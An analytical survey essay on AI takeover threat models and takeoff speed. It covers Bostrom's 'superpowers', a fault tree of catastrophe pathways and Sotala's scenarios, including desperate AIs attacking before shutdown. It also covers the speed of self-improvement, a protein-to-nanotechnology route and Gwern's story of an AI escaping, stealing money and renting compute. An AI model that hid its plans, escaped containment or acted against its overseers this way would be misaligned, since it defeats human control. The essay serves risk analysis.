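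The sharpest challenge came from a reader who compared the AI with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency. The NSA already had thousands of clever people, huge computing resources, secret access to other people's systems and the law on its side. If it could not carry out a given plan to take over the world, the reader asked, why would the plan work for an AI that still had to acquire all this? Others answered that the NSA can't multiply its staff by taking over computers, and that its staff would refuse to go far beyond their mission. One compared its 40,000 employees with a million copies of a top human mind. These answers are fair, but they make the plan's success depend less on its mechanism than on the number and loyalty of the copies. The number depends in turn on how much computing power the AI can get and how soon.

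Many of the proposals described slow takeovers. The reader with the Google story said it was a mistake to imagine an instant takeover, because an AI that expects people to destroy it on discovery would prefer a careful plan. In other proposals, the AI hid for twenty years, or took a few generations or five hundred years. Someone else said that if governments were watching for an escaped AI, it could stay small, pass itself off as ordinary criminal software, or spread as fast as possible and hope to disable the response. Only the last option is fast, and it is the most likely to alert people.

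An AI can't always safely wait, though. One reader put a 30% chance on the AI being no more intelligent than humans and, if so, a 60% chance on it having little time to act before people shut it down. Such an AI might act quickly because it is weak, which would not be a hard takeoff.

Two further criticisms concerned the method itself. A colleague of Grace's at MIRI, posting as Louie, wrote that collecting such stories was a waste of time because it draws attention to memorable but unlikely scenarios and gives people a false sense that they understand the matter. Another colleague replied that he had asked Grace to write the post. A reader argued instead that a mind that needs any particular technology to win is not a superintelligence, so no list could matter. This second view may be right about very capable systems, but it makes the claim impossible to check, and it includes no estimate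 of how long the AI would take, which could be a week or a century.

### From one ability to the rest

Bostrom approached the same problem through abilities. *Superintelligence 8*, another of the reading-group guides to his book, summarises the six "cognitive superpowers" that he thought most useful to an AI seeking control:

- intelligence amplification, for improving itself
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
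- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping control
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure
- technology research, for building military force and surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for everything else

An AI needn't begin with all six abilities. If it is very good at AI research, it can build the social skills it lacks. This answers critics who say that intelligence is many separate things and that no system will excel at all of them, since excelling at one may be enough to get the others.

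The speed of the conversion depends on which superpower the AI starts with. An AI with the first superpower works on itself directly. An AI with money or charm can hire or persuade human researchers to improve it, but they work at human speed. People may also refuse to trade with the AI. One reader worried that an AI could gain a large part of the world's wealth by trading, and another replied that governments would close the electronic markets rather than let one trader dominate them.

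Bostrom's definition of a superpower also makes it harder to use his list as evidence of a fast takeoff. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global civilization. An AI with a hacking superpower is therefore already much better at hacking than everyone else put together, so it is unsurprising that it could gain a great deal of power. The hard part is acquiring the superpower. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, this happens first, when an intelligence explosion gives the AI whatever superpowers it lacked. The AI then prepares in secret and finally acts in the open. If the explosion takes a decade, the AI has the same six superpowers at the end of a soft takeoff.

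Bostrom links intelligence with power by making much the same comparison between humans and other animals as Yudkowsky's slogans did. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in a review that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans and brought no comparable gain in power, so an AI might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. In the guide's discussion, one reader added that humans of 20,000 years ago had few of today's powers, so the rest must have come from accumulated culture. Another replied that those humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

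Both points seem right, and together they make the example of humans a poor argument for expecting a fast takeover. Humans took tens of thousands of years to turn their advantage into control of the planet. An AI would need less time because it could read what people had to discover, but that reason doesn't depend on the comparison with chimpanzees.

### Putting the branches together

None of these lists shows how its items combine. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) addresses this with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to analyse failures in nuclear power stations. The accident under study goes at the top, with its possible causes below. An AND gate means that all the events beneath it must happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough.

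At the top of their tree is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. Six conditions must all hold for it to happen:

1. A takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
2. Somebody builds a "seed AI" that can start one.
3. Containment fails, so that the AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead big enough for complete world domination.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
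5. It doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Most of the alternatives appear further down. For instance, a seed AI could be a new design or an emulated brain, and emulation needs three steps, all of which must work. Many branches end in a box marked "other", which makes the list formally complete, as already discussed.

Takeoff speed appears under the tree's third condition. Barrett and Baum list three mechanisms for a hard takeoff: the AI finds plenty of spare hardware, develops faster hardware, or develops smarter software. They list the same three for a soft takeoff, with "gradually" in place of "rapidly". This is probably the tree's most instructive feature for the dispute over speed, because it shows that naming a mechanism doesn't settle how fast it runs. An AI that writes better AI software belongs under both headings until someone measures how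 much each improvement speeds up the next.

The two kinds of takeoff join at an OR gate, so either can lead to the catastrophe at the top. In a soft takeoff, enhanced humans might keep up with the AI, and trainers might correct its goals while it is still growing, but a hard takeoff leaves no time for either.

One gate in this part is unclear. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if the containment of the finished superintelligence fails. In the next sentence they say that the AI must take off *and* escape containment. They must have meant the second version. Under the first, an AI would gain decisive advantage merely by becoming superintelligent, however well people contained it, so answering the capability question would also answer the impact question.

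Elsewhere they mark two gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether one safety measure built into the seed AI would be enough or whether all four on their list would be needed. If each measure independently has an even chance of failing, the design has a 6% chance of being unsafe under an AND gate, where all four must fail, and a 94% chance under an OR gate, where one failure is enough.

That example needs invented numbers because the tree contains none and treats every event as either true or false. Barrett and Baum write that many of the quantities are highly uncertain and that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. To work out how far safety research would help, an analyst would have to estimate its effect separately on 30 possible failures, because there are three approaches to making goals safe, each can go wrong in five ways, and each failure can happen before or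 during takeoff. Barrett and Baum also say that their selection of safeguards isn't comprehensive and that they expect the model to change. They offer it as a way to communicate, find the main uncertainties and prepare for adding numbers later.

Ten years later, the field still has trouble quantifying risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, describes a tradition of AI catastrophe analyses that identify actors, capabilities and pathways but are difficult to use directly for choosing between safeguards or setting limits on risk. Barrett and Baum's tree also lacks information about takeoff speed. Even with a probability on every event, it would give no dates or durations, only the division into hard and soft takeoff that they put in at the start.

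### Danger without a hard takeoff

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, wanted to answer critics who think they can dismiss the danger by rejecting one premise of the usual story. His *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) describes four ways an AI could gain a decisive advantage. Three are sudden and are the same mechanisms that Barrett and Baum used. In the fourth, firms automate one job after another to save money until AI systems run large parts of society. The four are far from independent, because one can lead to another. For example, an AI that has gradually gained a great deal of power might then find a way to improve itself quickly.

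Two years later, Sotala's book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* built on the fault tree and extended the list. Sotala lowered the bar from a decisive strategic advantage to a "major" one, meaning enough power to threaten a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. An AI might reach that level with a few crucial capabilities, such as cyberwarfare or social manipulation, while remaining mediocre at everything else. He also listed ways an AI might become free to act. It might escape, or its owners might release it for profit, for a cause, out of desperation or because they trust it. It might also stay formally confined while people follow its advice so faithfully that it is effectively in charge.

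Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, illustrated the possible combinations with four scenarios:

| Scenario | How the AI gets its power | Does it need a hard takeoff? |
|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | An intelligence explosion, an escape and a secret build-up before a strike | As usually told, yes |
| The gradual takeover | Firms, governments and individuals hand over more and more decisions | No |
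| The wars of the desperate AIs | Several weak systems attack early, each fearing that a rival will win | No |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | A company follows its AI adviser until it dominates the world | No |

The options in Sotala's summary allow many more combinations, 324 in all, from two levels of advantage, nine sources of capability, nine ways of becoming free, and a choice between one AI and several. This total is a poor guide to probability because the combinations share a small number of parts and some make little sense. Sotala gave no probabilities and concluded that people would have to judge the plausibility of each path separately.

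The desperate AIs show most clearly how danger and speed come apart. In the full chapter, which also appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), Sotala used a simple model of when a rational AI would attack. If the attack would succeed with probability P, the AI attacks when

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation),

where U is the value that the AI places on each outcome. Say that success is worth 100 to it and failure 0. If cooperation is worth 60, it attacks only when its chance of success is above 60%. If it expects people to shut it down, or a rival to win, cooperation may be worth only 10, and then it attacks at anything above 10%. Such an AI could kill millions of people and still lose. Nothing in this story requires any AI to improve quickly, or to improve at all.

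Past cyberattacks, several of which Sotala cites, show the same difference on a small scale. In 2017 the WannaCry software infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health services. An earlier attack on Ukraine's electricity grid cut off about half the homes in a region of some 1.3 million people. One of Grace's readers drew the distinction using Stuxnet, a program that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Whoever sent it could break the machines but could not use them to run a nuclear programme. Computer intrusion is the fastest of the five kinds of mechanism, but so far it has given attackers much more power to damage things than to control them.

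Writers in this literature use the word "hard" for very different speeds. Sotala describes a collective takeoff, in which many AIs trade with one another and leave the human economy behind, and cites an estimate by the writer J. Storrs Hall. In Hall's estimate, the AI population grows from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling about every seven months. Sotala presents this as a hard takeoff, but anyone who uses "hard" to mean days to months would call a ten-year takeoff soft.

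Sotala warned that too much attention to hard takeoffs can hide the fact that an AI could gain a major or even decisive advantage without one. His list supports this point well. Adding such scenarios to the list can therefore raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe without raising that of a hard takeoff, as three of his four examples would.

The lists do suggest that the speed of nearly every mechanism depends on the level of technology, which some readers complained that Grace had not specified. Sotala observes that a speed explosion can go only as fast as human help with manufacturing allows, and that automation may have removed much of that limit by the time someone builds the AI. The same holds for most of the mechanisms that Grace collected. In 1920 a hacker would have had no computers to seize, and in 2014 a hacker who seized every computer would have controlled many office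 machines but few factories. In an economy where software already runs the factories, the warehouses and the robots that repair them, the same intrusion might bring physical power within days.

Secrecy also makes it harder to classify a takeover as fast or slow. If an AI prepares unnoticed for twenty years and then acts within a week, the whole takeover is slow, but institutions have only that week to respond.

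## Lists of what could speed up or slow down AI self-improvement

Most of those routes to power start with an AI that already outperforms people. The capability question is how quickly an AI could reach that level, and people have listed what would speed up or slow down self-improvement.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated and partly revised the case for acceleration that he had made against Hanson in 2008. He asked what return an AI gets when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

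Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, meaning each round of fission produced 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the last, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on both how long each round takes and how much growth it produces.

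Yudkowsky expects rounds of self-improvement to be short because an AI can rewrite its code, or rent or steal computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He points out that an investment returning 1.001-fold every hour is far better than one returning 100-fold every year. The hourly return compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year, but only if it holds for nearly 9,000 rounds. The dispute is over whether self-improvement would sustain it that long.

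*Why AI may not foom* models self-improvement with the equation du/dt = su, where u is the AI's intelligence and s is its rate of return. Intelligence then doubles every 0.69/s units of time, but the equation doesn't determine whether that is minutes or years. In August 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* still described the time needed for one cycle of self-improvement as neglected.

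### Bigger, faster, more numerous or better designed

Yudkowsky considered four ways an AI could use its gains: building a larger mind, running faster, making more copies of itself, or improving its design. His evidence on size comes from evolution. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra neurons had brought little benefit, our ancestors' brains should have shrunk as their design improved, because a smaller brain could then have done the same work with less energy. They grew instead, so better design must have made extra size more worthwhile.

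This counts against the idea that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, but it doesn't show how much a larger brain adds to intelligence. Yudkowsky admitted that the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains "tells us very little", because most of the difference between the species is probably in the design. That weakens his earlier slogan about giving an AI a thousand times as much hardware.

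Yudkowsky compared the speed of brains and computers by how many steps each can carry out one after another. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, or fewer than ten million times a day, while a 2013 processor could carry out about 10^14 steps a day. Fast thought helps a mathematician more than an astronomer, who has to wait for telescope time. Yudkowsky noted that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their researchers' brains limit them more than their instruments do. By 2013 he no longer expected the feedback loop of ever-faster chips to matter much. He thought better software would bring larger gains sooner.

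For population, Yudkowsky used a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov played a team of more than 50,000 people over the internet. About 5,000 voted on a typical move, and Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human minds combine badly, because people can't copy skills from one mind to another, whereas AIs could. He later added that Kasparov read the team's forum during the game, which substantially weakens the example.

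He sees a bigger example of the same thing in science. In his judgment, the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though there were far more scientists. He mostly blames human institutions, whose faults a single AI spread over many computers needn't share. But he also mentions that problems may be getting harder, or that discoveries may have to come one after another. In either case, a million AI researchers would have much the same trouble as a million human ones. People can therefore put this lack of acceleration on either list, depending on how they explain it.

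Yudkowsky bases his case for expecting rapid growth mainly on the design of minds. He sees no sign that evolution needed ever longer to produce each improvement in our ancestors' brains, and he thinks human minds leave a great deal of room for improvement. He therefore thinks a middle course between stalling and explosive growth is unlikely. The weak point is his use of evidence from evolution to predict how hard engineering will be. He says the two kinds of difficulty almost certainly follow different curves, and he had no measurements of the engineering curve.

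Sotala instead looked for evidence in studies of human skill. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, drafted in 2016 and published in 2017, he describes expertise as a stock of mental representations that let someone see at once what matters in a situation. People build these representations through practice with feedback. Weather forecasters get quick, clear feedback and become good at their job, whereas intelligence analysts may never learn whether they were right.

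Sceptics had argued that greater intelligence soon stops helping because the world is too unpredictable. Sotala responded by citing a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs beat professional analysts who had access to secret information. These "superforecasters" predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. So ordinary human performance is below the limit of what is possible, even in a field as unpredictable as politics. But tripling the forecasting horizon is a modest gain compared with what an intelligence explosion would require.

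Sotala concluded that it remains plausible that AI could take over the leading role within days or weeks, since nobody has found a meaningful minimum time for reaching superhuman ability. This supports the claim that such a fast takeover is possible, but not that it is likely. His account of expertise also implies a limit on speed, because an AI that needs feedback can't learn faster than the feedback arrives.

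### Seven limits and their answers

In January 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked on an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He suggested economic growth, investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. Two AI researchers, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, discussed these seven factors in an online article, *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011), and in a 2012 book chapter of the same name. They argued that none was likely to be a serious bottleneck once an AI as good as the best human researchers existed.

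Some of Loosemore and Goertzel's answers are easy to accept. Governments and companies would invest heavily in such an AI whatever the state of the economy, and signals travel so much faster in silicon than between neurons that the speed of light still allows a large speedup. Their answer on experiments is more doubtful. They write that laboratories complain that scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow, and it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached both limits at once. That is a good reason to think experiments are not the tightest limit now, but their scenario multiplies scientists' abilities by up to a thousand, and they can't say how far off the next limit is.

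Software complexity shows how the answers depend on one another. If the AI finds its own software too hard to improve, they say, it can leave the software alone and develop hardware that runs a thousand times faster. Yet they also say that developing faster hardware would require a research laboratory and possibly slow experiments. Yudkowsky would take the opposite approach and improve the software, partly because processors had gained little speed since 2004. Each approach may work, but dismissing the obstacles separately doesn't help a reader who doubts both.

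In a forum discussion of *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, one reader objected that the article barely deals with software complexity and pointed to the theory of computational complexity. If some problems are inherently much harder than others, as most computer scientists believe, then huge increases in computing power may bring little progress on the harder ones. Yudkowsky calls the extreme version an "intelligence fizzle", in which millions of copies of a genius accomplish only slightly more than one. His evidence from brain evolution counts against this version but doesn't rule out milder ones.

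The article's idea of an explosion is also looser than a hard takeoff, so someone could accept all of Loosemore and Goertzel's answers and still expect a soft takeoff. They mean a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times human intelligence, and they would count even a rise that took a century as "an explosion of sorts". They consider a first doubling that takes five years and one that takes two months. A thousandfold rise needs about ten doublings, so at a constant pace it would take fifty years in the first case and twenty months in the second.

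The futurist Peter Bishop, whose reply appears with Loosemore and Goertzel's chapter, questioned their assumption that the AI would understand its own design. People might build an intelligent neural network without understanding how it thinks, and the network might not understand itself either. His guess fit the systems that came later. An AI can still improve itself by testing better ways of training a network without understanding every part of it, but trial and error takes computing power and time.

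### Christiano turns the list around

Christiano used the same method against a fast takeoff. His 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, which, as Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, revisits some of Hanson's arguments and adds new ones, starts from two claims. It is easier to build a worse version of something than a good one, and a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have nearly as large an effect. The world should therefore change radically before the most powerful systems arrive. He then went through the reasons people give for expecting otherwise:

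| Argument for a fast takeoff | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|
| Humans vastly outperform chimpanzees | Evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, but AI developers will |
| Few people will try to build general AI | He doesn't believe it |
| General AI depends on a secret ingredient | Why think so? |
| AI improves radically once it is general enough | It will cross that threshold long before it transforms the world |
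| Understanding arrives all at once | Why think so? |
| General AI will be much quicker to put to use | A worse version will take an intermediate time |
| General AI will improve itself | A worse version will already do so, more slowly |
| Enlarging a trained model produces a jump | Someone will train a worse model before that |

The last three answers all depend on the premise that a worse version will exist and be useful. Yudkowsky disputed this in 2021, arguing that a system with 95% of the necessary technology might not have even 10% of the effect. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contained few new ideas compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. An almost-critical reactor preceded Fermi's critical one by only about an hour.

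Christiano conceded that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to his rule, but his broader point about self-improvement still holds. Better technology already raises output, which funds further improvements in technology, so AI improving AI could be part of this existing loop and need not start a new growth curve.

A reader suggested that the secret ingredient might be an algorithm whose running time grows much more slowly with problem size, making some task suddenly feasible. Christiano replied that he knew of no such discovery with a significant economic impact, and that even one example would make him more sympathetic to the idea. The reader could offer only a niche example from unpublished research.

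For each argument that progress will jump, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives counterarguments, a verdict and often the findings that would change that verdict. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years in the history of technology, and none of the arguments persuaded its researchers that AI was likely to be exceptional.

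One argument is that after building a single general AI, a developer could quickly run huge numbers of copies. AI Impacts answers that this is true of all software. A new audio player can also spread to millions of machines, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying only enlarges a jump that has already happened. This answer again assumes a nearly-as-good predecessor, so it gives Christiano's list less independent support than it seems to.

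AI Impacts acknowledges that an intelligence explosion can also make a takeoff fast without any single jump, but it argues that feedback loops are common and seldom come to dominate the world. Strong evidence of an unusually fast and persistent loop, or models of the existing relationships that imply very rapid growth, would change its view.

### Explosive growth with even odds

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. It defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous maximum by more than 30%. The paper is about the economy, so its conclusions bear mainly on the impact question, but the same feedback mathematics applies to AI research.

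One argument that AI could accelerate growth starts with an economy with output Y = AK^β, where A is the level of technology and K is capital, including AI workers. Research raises technology according to (1/A)(dA/dt) ∝ A^(−φ)I^λ, where I is investment in research, λ measures how well research scales with investment, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. One estimate of λ/φ for the American economy is about 0.32, so β only has to exceed 0.68. Economists often take β to be 1, since doubling all the machines and workers should double output.

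This loop doesn't stop when ideas get harder to find, because the economy can add capital as well as ideas. An AI that improves only its software, on a fixed stock of computers, can't add capital, so the corresponding ratio, r, has to exceed 1 by itself.

Another argument for explosive growth requires no new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that computing power equal to one worker would cost about $15,000 if the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that price, explosive growth would require an economy to save and invest about 20% of its output, as many have done. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the cost rises to $150,000 and the required saving rate to 100%. The conclusion therefore depends on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of ten, though falling hardware prices would make the higher figure matter less over time.

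Their remaining argument for explosive growth allows for bottlenecks. If AI can't do a fraction f of all tasks but does the rest in unlimited quantity, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is negative. The further ρ is below zero, the more a shortage in one task holds back the others. With f at 10% and ρ at −1, output rises 100-fold. Even with the most severe bottlenecks it rises tenfold, because all the workers and machines move to the remaining tenth of the work. With f at 50% and ρ at −1, however, output rises only fourfold. The growth rate also depends on how long automation takes, and a 100-fold rise meets their definition of explosive growth if it takes less than about 17 years.

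They also consider obstacles, including regulation, scarce land and energy, problems with making AI do what people want, and a preference for human-made goods. On a likelihood scale they define, they judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, for example, England banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated the bans. Regulation could prevent a hard takeoff more easily, because a rule that delays deployment by five years prevents a takeoff that would have taken months, even if the rule eventually fails.

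Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but they warn against high confidence in that figure. Davidson's earlier estimate, which they cite, was 30%. Neither figure is the probability of a hard takeoff. Output growing 30% a year takes more than two and a half years to double, so it would pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff if that growth lasted long enough before any faster doubling.

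### Data, computing power and waiting for results

Sandberg's seven limits don't include training data. The closest is gathering empirical information, which Loosemore and Goertzel took to mean laboratory experiments. Developers have since begun to build AI by training large neural networks on enormous numbers of examples. Erdil and Besiroglu write that performance now seems to depend mostly on the number of examples and the size of the network, and that computing power determines how much of either a developer can use. Copyright law could also restrict the supply of data.

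The usual answer is that a human brain learns from far less data, which shows that more efficient methods are possible but not how long an AI would take to find them. AI can also create its own practice material in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results. Sotala's distinction between good and bad feedback suggests that this will help much less with decisions whose results come slowly or are hard to judge. An AI might improve quickly at writing code but slowly at judging which research projects are worth a year's work.

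Computing power limits the experiments an AI can run and the number of its copies. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. More efficient software eases this limit, but estimates of how fast it improves vary. In computer vision, one study found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, and another found every nine months. Over a decade, those rates give improvements of about 180-fold and 10,000-fold.

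Physical feedback is the hardest factor to speed up by thinking. Yudkowsky compared slow sensors and robots to the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor, because they could limit the speed of the whole process. But he argued that a fast AI would be like a civilisation with a slow internet connection: it would work out everything it could from existing data and look for faster tools. He thought if an AI could predict protein structures by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon.

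DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since become good enough at predicting protein structures to replace some laboratory methods, but nanotechnology did not soon follow. This only partly tests Yudkowsky's scenario, because AlphaFold 2 is a specialised program and he imagined a general AI that would go on to do the engineering. In 2021 he said that AlphaFold had not yet had much effect on the real world, and that people could already design a vaccine in a day, with bureaucracy taking up the rest of the time.

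### A graph of cruxes and the missing obstacle

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to connect such considerations, building on an earlier diagram of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Its researchers drew a graph with cruxes and outcomes as nodes and arrows showing which nodes affect which others. They also began building a software version that could take probabilities as inputs.

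Such a graph can be used to calculate how much a disagreement matters. Suppose two people agree that a fast takeoff has a 60% chance if the returns to AI research stay high and a 5% chance if they don't. If one of them gives high returns an 80% chance, that person should expect a fast takeoff with 49% probability. If the other gives high returns a 20% chance, the probability is 16%. Their disagreement about returns is worth investigating because it changes the forecast so much. But people still have to estimate the 60% and the 5% themselves, and the graph can't include an obstacle that nobody has thought of.

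Leaving an obstacle off these lists matters more than leaving off an accelerator, because a single obstacle can be enough to limit the overall speed. For example, a round of AI research might take 100 days: 60 for thinking and programming, 30 for running tests and 10 for something nobody listed. If AI does the thinking and programming a thousand times faster, the round still takes about 40 days. If unlimited computing power then makes the tests instantaneous, it takes just over ten. Research is now almost ten times faster, but no further improvement to the thinking, programming or tests can make it much faster.

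Loosemore and Goertzel admitted that the "least-anticipated factor" might turn out to limit the rate, which doesn't fit well with their conclusion that an explosion should not be "a subject of serious doubt". Christiano was more careful about his own list, writing that he probably didn't yet understand the core arguments for a fast takeoff and suspected they were missing from it or badly stated there.

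An obstacle missing from the lists may not be permanent. Yudkowsky points out that uranium does nothing to remove the control rods that slow its reaction, but an AI could work on whatever is delaying it. How much time that saves depends on the cause of the delay. If a ten-day delay is a wait for human approval, the AI's owners could drop the requirement in an afternoon, but if it is the time a chip factory needs to process a batch of silicon, somebody has to invent and build a faster factory.

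## Step-by-step accounts of an AI gaining physical power

In the best-known account of how software could gain physical power, an AI needs no ordinary factories. Yudkowsky published the account in a 2008 book chapter, and *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* quotes its steps. The AI learns to design proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells, and uses them to make a crude machine. That machine makes better machines, eventually producing molecular nanotechnology, which is machinery that builds objects molecule by molecule and can copy itself.

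Yudkowsky guessed that this would take about a week from when the AI could first solve the protein problem. He imagined a mind running a million times faster than a human one, so a week would give it about 19,000 years of thought. He assumed that such a mind would exist, and his story covers only the impact question.

### Five steps in a week

| Step | Time available | What has to work without trial and error |
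|---|---|---|
| Design proteins that will do chosen jobs together | Very little, but enough for so fast a mind | Every design, from calculation alone |
| Have commercial laboratories make them | About three days | The manufacture |
| Persuade or pay somebody to combine them | Hours | A stranger's handling of an unfamiliar job |
| Obtain a crude machine that follows instructions | Hours | Many new parts acting together |
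| Use it to build better machines, up to nanotechnology | The rest of the week | Each generation of machines |

Only the week and the three days come from Yudkowsky, who noted that some laboratories advertised three-day delivery. The other times come from fitting the remaining steps into the rest of the week.

Each order takes three days, so the AI has time for at most two in the week. If its designs need ten rounds of correction, the laboratory work alone takes a month. A hundred rounds take ten months, and a thousand take eight years. Ordering many variants at once might reduce the number of rounds, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for each. Whether the story describes a hard takeoff therefore depends on how much testing 19,000 years of thought can replace, and nobody knows how to estimate that.

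Research since 2008 has tested part of the first step. AlphaFold 2 has made predicting a protein's shape routine, but the AI in the story has the harder task of designing new proteins that perform particular functions together. Researchers have made progress on design too, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry recognized work on both prediction and design. But designers still make and test batches of candidates because many fail. Designing a set of proteins that forms a programmable machine is also much harder than designing one protein that does a single job.

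Sceptics and believers can both cite this record. Sceptics can point out that scientists solved the famous prediction problem in the story and no takeover followed. This refutes anyone who thought prediction was the only obstacle, but Yudkowsky listed four further steps. Believers are right that showing a doubtful step to be possible should raise the estimate for the whole route. If each of the five steps independently had an even chance, the route had about a 3% chance, and granting all of the first step would raise that to about 6%. But much of the doubt was always about the last two steps, and AlphaFold has little bearing on those.

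The way scientists solved the prediction problem also weakens the story, because laboratories around the world got the results before any AI could exploit them in secret. This is roughly what one would expect from the parody of the story about the 1920 telephone AI.

Living cells show that something like the last two steps is possible, since their protein machinery follows instructions and copies itself. But evolution took an enormous amount of time to produce cells, and they mostly make more cells. No one has turned that machinery into general-purpose manufacturing. Each generation of machines also has to work before it can build the next, so the AI can't run all its tests at once.

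### Bostrom's phases

Bostrom included the protein story in *Superintelligence* as an illustration, but his own takeover scenario doesn't depend on any particular technology. It has four phases. In the first, people do most of the work of improving the AI, until it becomes better than they are at designing AI. Then come the intelligence explosion, secret preparation and open action already described. The AI stops hiding once it is strong enough not to need secrecy.

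This account is more precise about the order of events than Yudkowsky's story. It separates growth in ability from growth in power and includes two thresholds, when the AI overtakes its designers and when it no longer needs to hide. A forecaster could try to estimate a date for either threshold. But the phases have no fixed lengths, so the secret preparation could take a day or thirty years.

Bostrom also left the AI's plan largely open, requiring only that it not be so stupid that people today could foresee its failure. Refuting one plan therefore doesn't refute the scenario, but critics also have few steps to check.

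### A takeover with a clock

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern filled in many of the missing details in a 2022 short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. Gwern set out to imagine a hard takeoff that used only known kinds of neural network and the known effects of making them larger. The opening sections are headed "1 Second", "1 Minute", "1 Hour", "1 Day" and "1 Week", so readers can check whether each event fits the time allowed.

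A researcher at a fictional company starts a routine experiment, in which a program evolves other learning programs, and goes out to a bar. The run is below the legal limit for reporting. Within an hour the resulting system, HQU, is doing unusually well. During the night it forms a concept of itself as an agent in the world, then reads an old web page about "Clippy", a rogue AI that wants to make paperclips. HQU assigns a probability of 0.001% that it is Clippy.

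That tiny probability matters because HQU calculates that an AI which seized control of its own scoring system would receive an enormous reward. HQU's choices shift towards what Clippy would do, and it treats each such choice as further evidence that it is Clippy. It escapes through a security flaw, steals money and rents computing power, and by Sunday it is spending $50 million an hour.

Some of these numbers are consistent with each other. In Gwern's story, HQU's belief reaches 0.1% and then grows by one unit of log odds an hour. If the logarithm is the natural one, HQU would reach even odds in about seven hours, which fits the timetable. But a few hundred million dollars lasts less than a day at $50 million an hour, so the AI must either finish its thinking very soon or find another source of income. No one could check Bostrom's phases this way, though detail like Gwern's can also make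 a story feel more probable than it is.

Gwern is least exact about the step that matters most to the dispute over speed, where the AI becomes dangerous. He gives six possible reasons why HQU suddenly outperforms its predecessors, from a repaired memory error to plain luck, and introduces each with "perhaps". The researchers in the story had expected that only a model at least a hundred times larger than the biggest existing ones could form a concept of itself. Anyone who agrees with Christiano that a slightly worse version will come first can therefore reject the story at this step, even if they accept the theft and the rented computers. One reader who took the technical references seriously couldn't work out what argument they were supposed to support.

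Unlike Yudkowsky's story, this one gives the AI a reason to hurry. After escaping, the AI considers lying low for years or decades, which would improve its chances if nobody had noticed the escape. But it has only one copy of itself and can't be sure that its makers aren't already hunting for it, so it acts quickly. Sotala's desperate AIs similarly attack early because waiting looks dangerous. In the story, hurrying is a mistake, since the researcher is still asleep. A better-informed AI with the same abilities would have chosen a slow takeover, so even a complete account of what an AI can do might not be enough to predict how fast it would act.

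### RAND tries to break the routes

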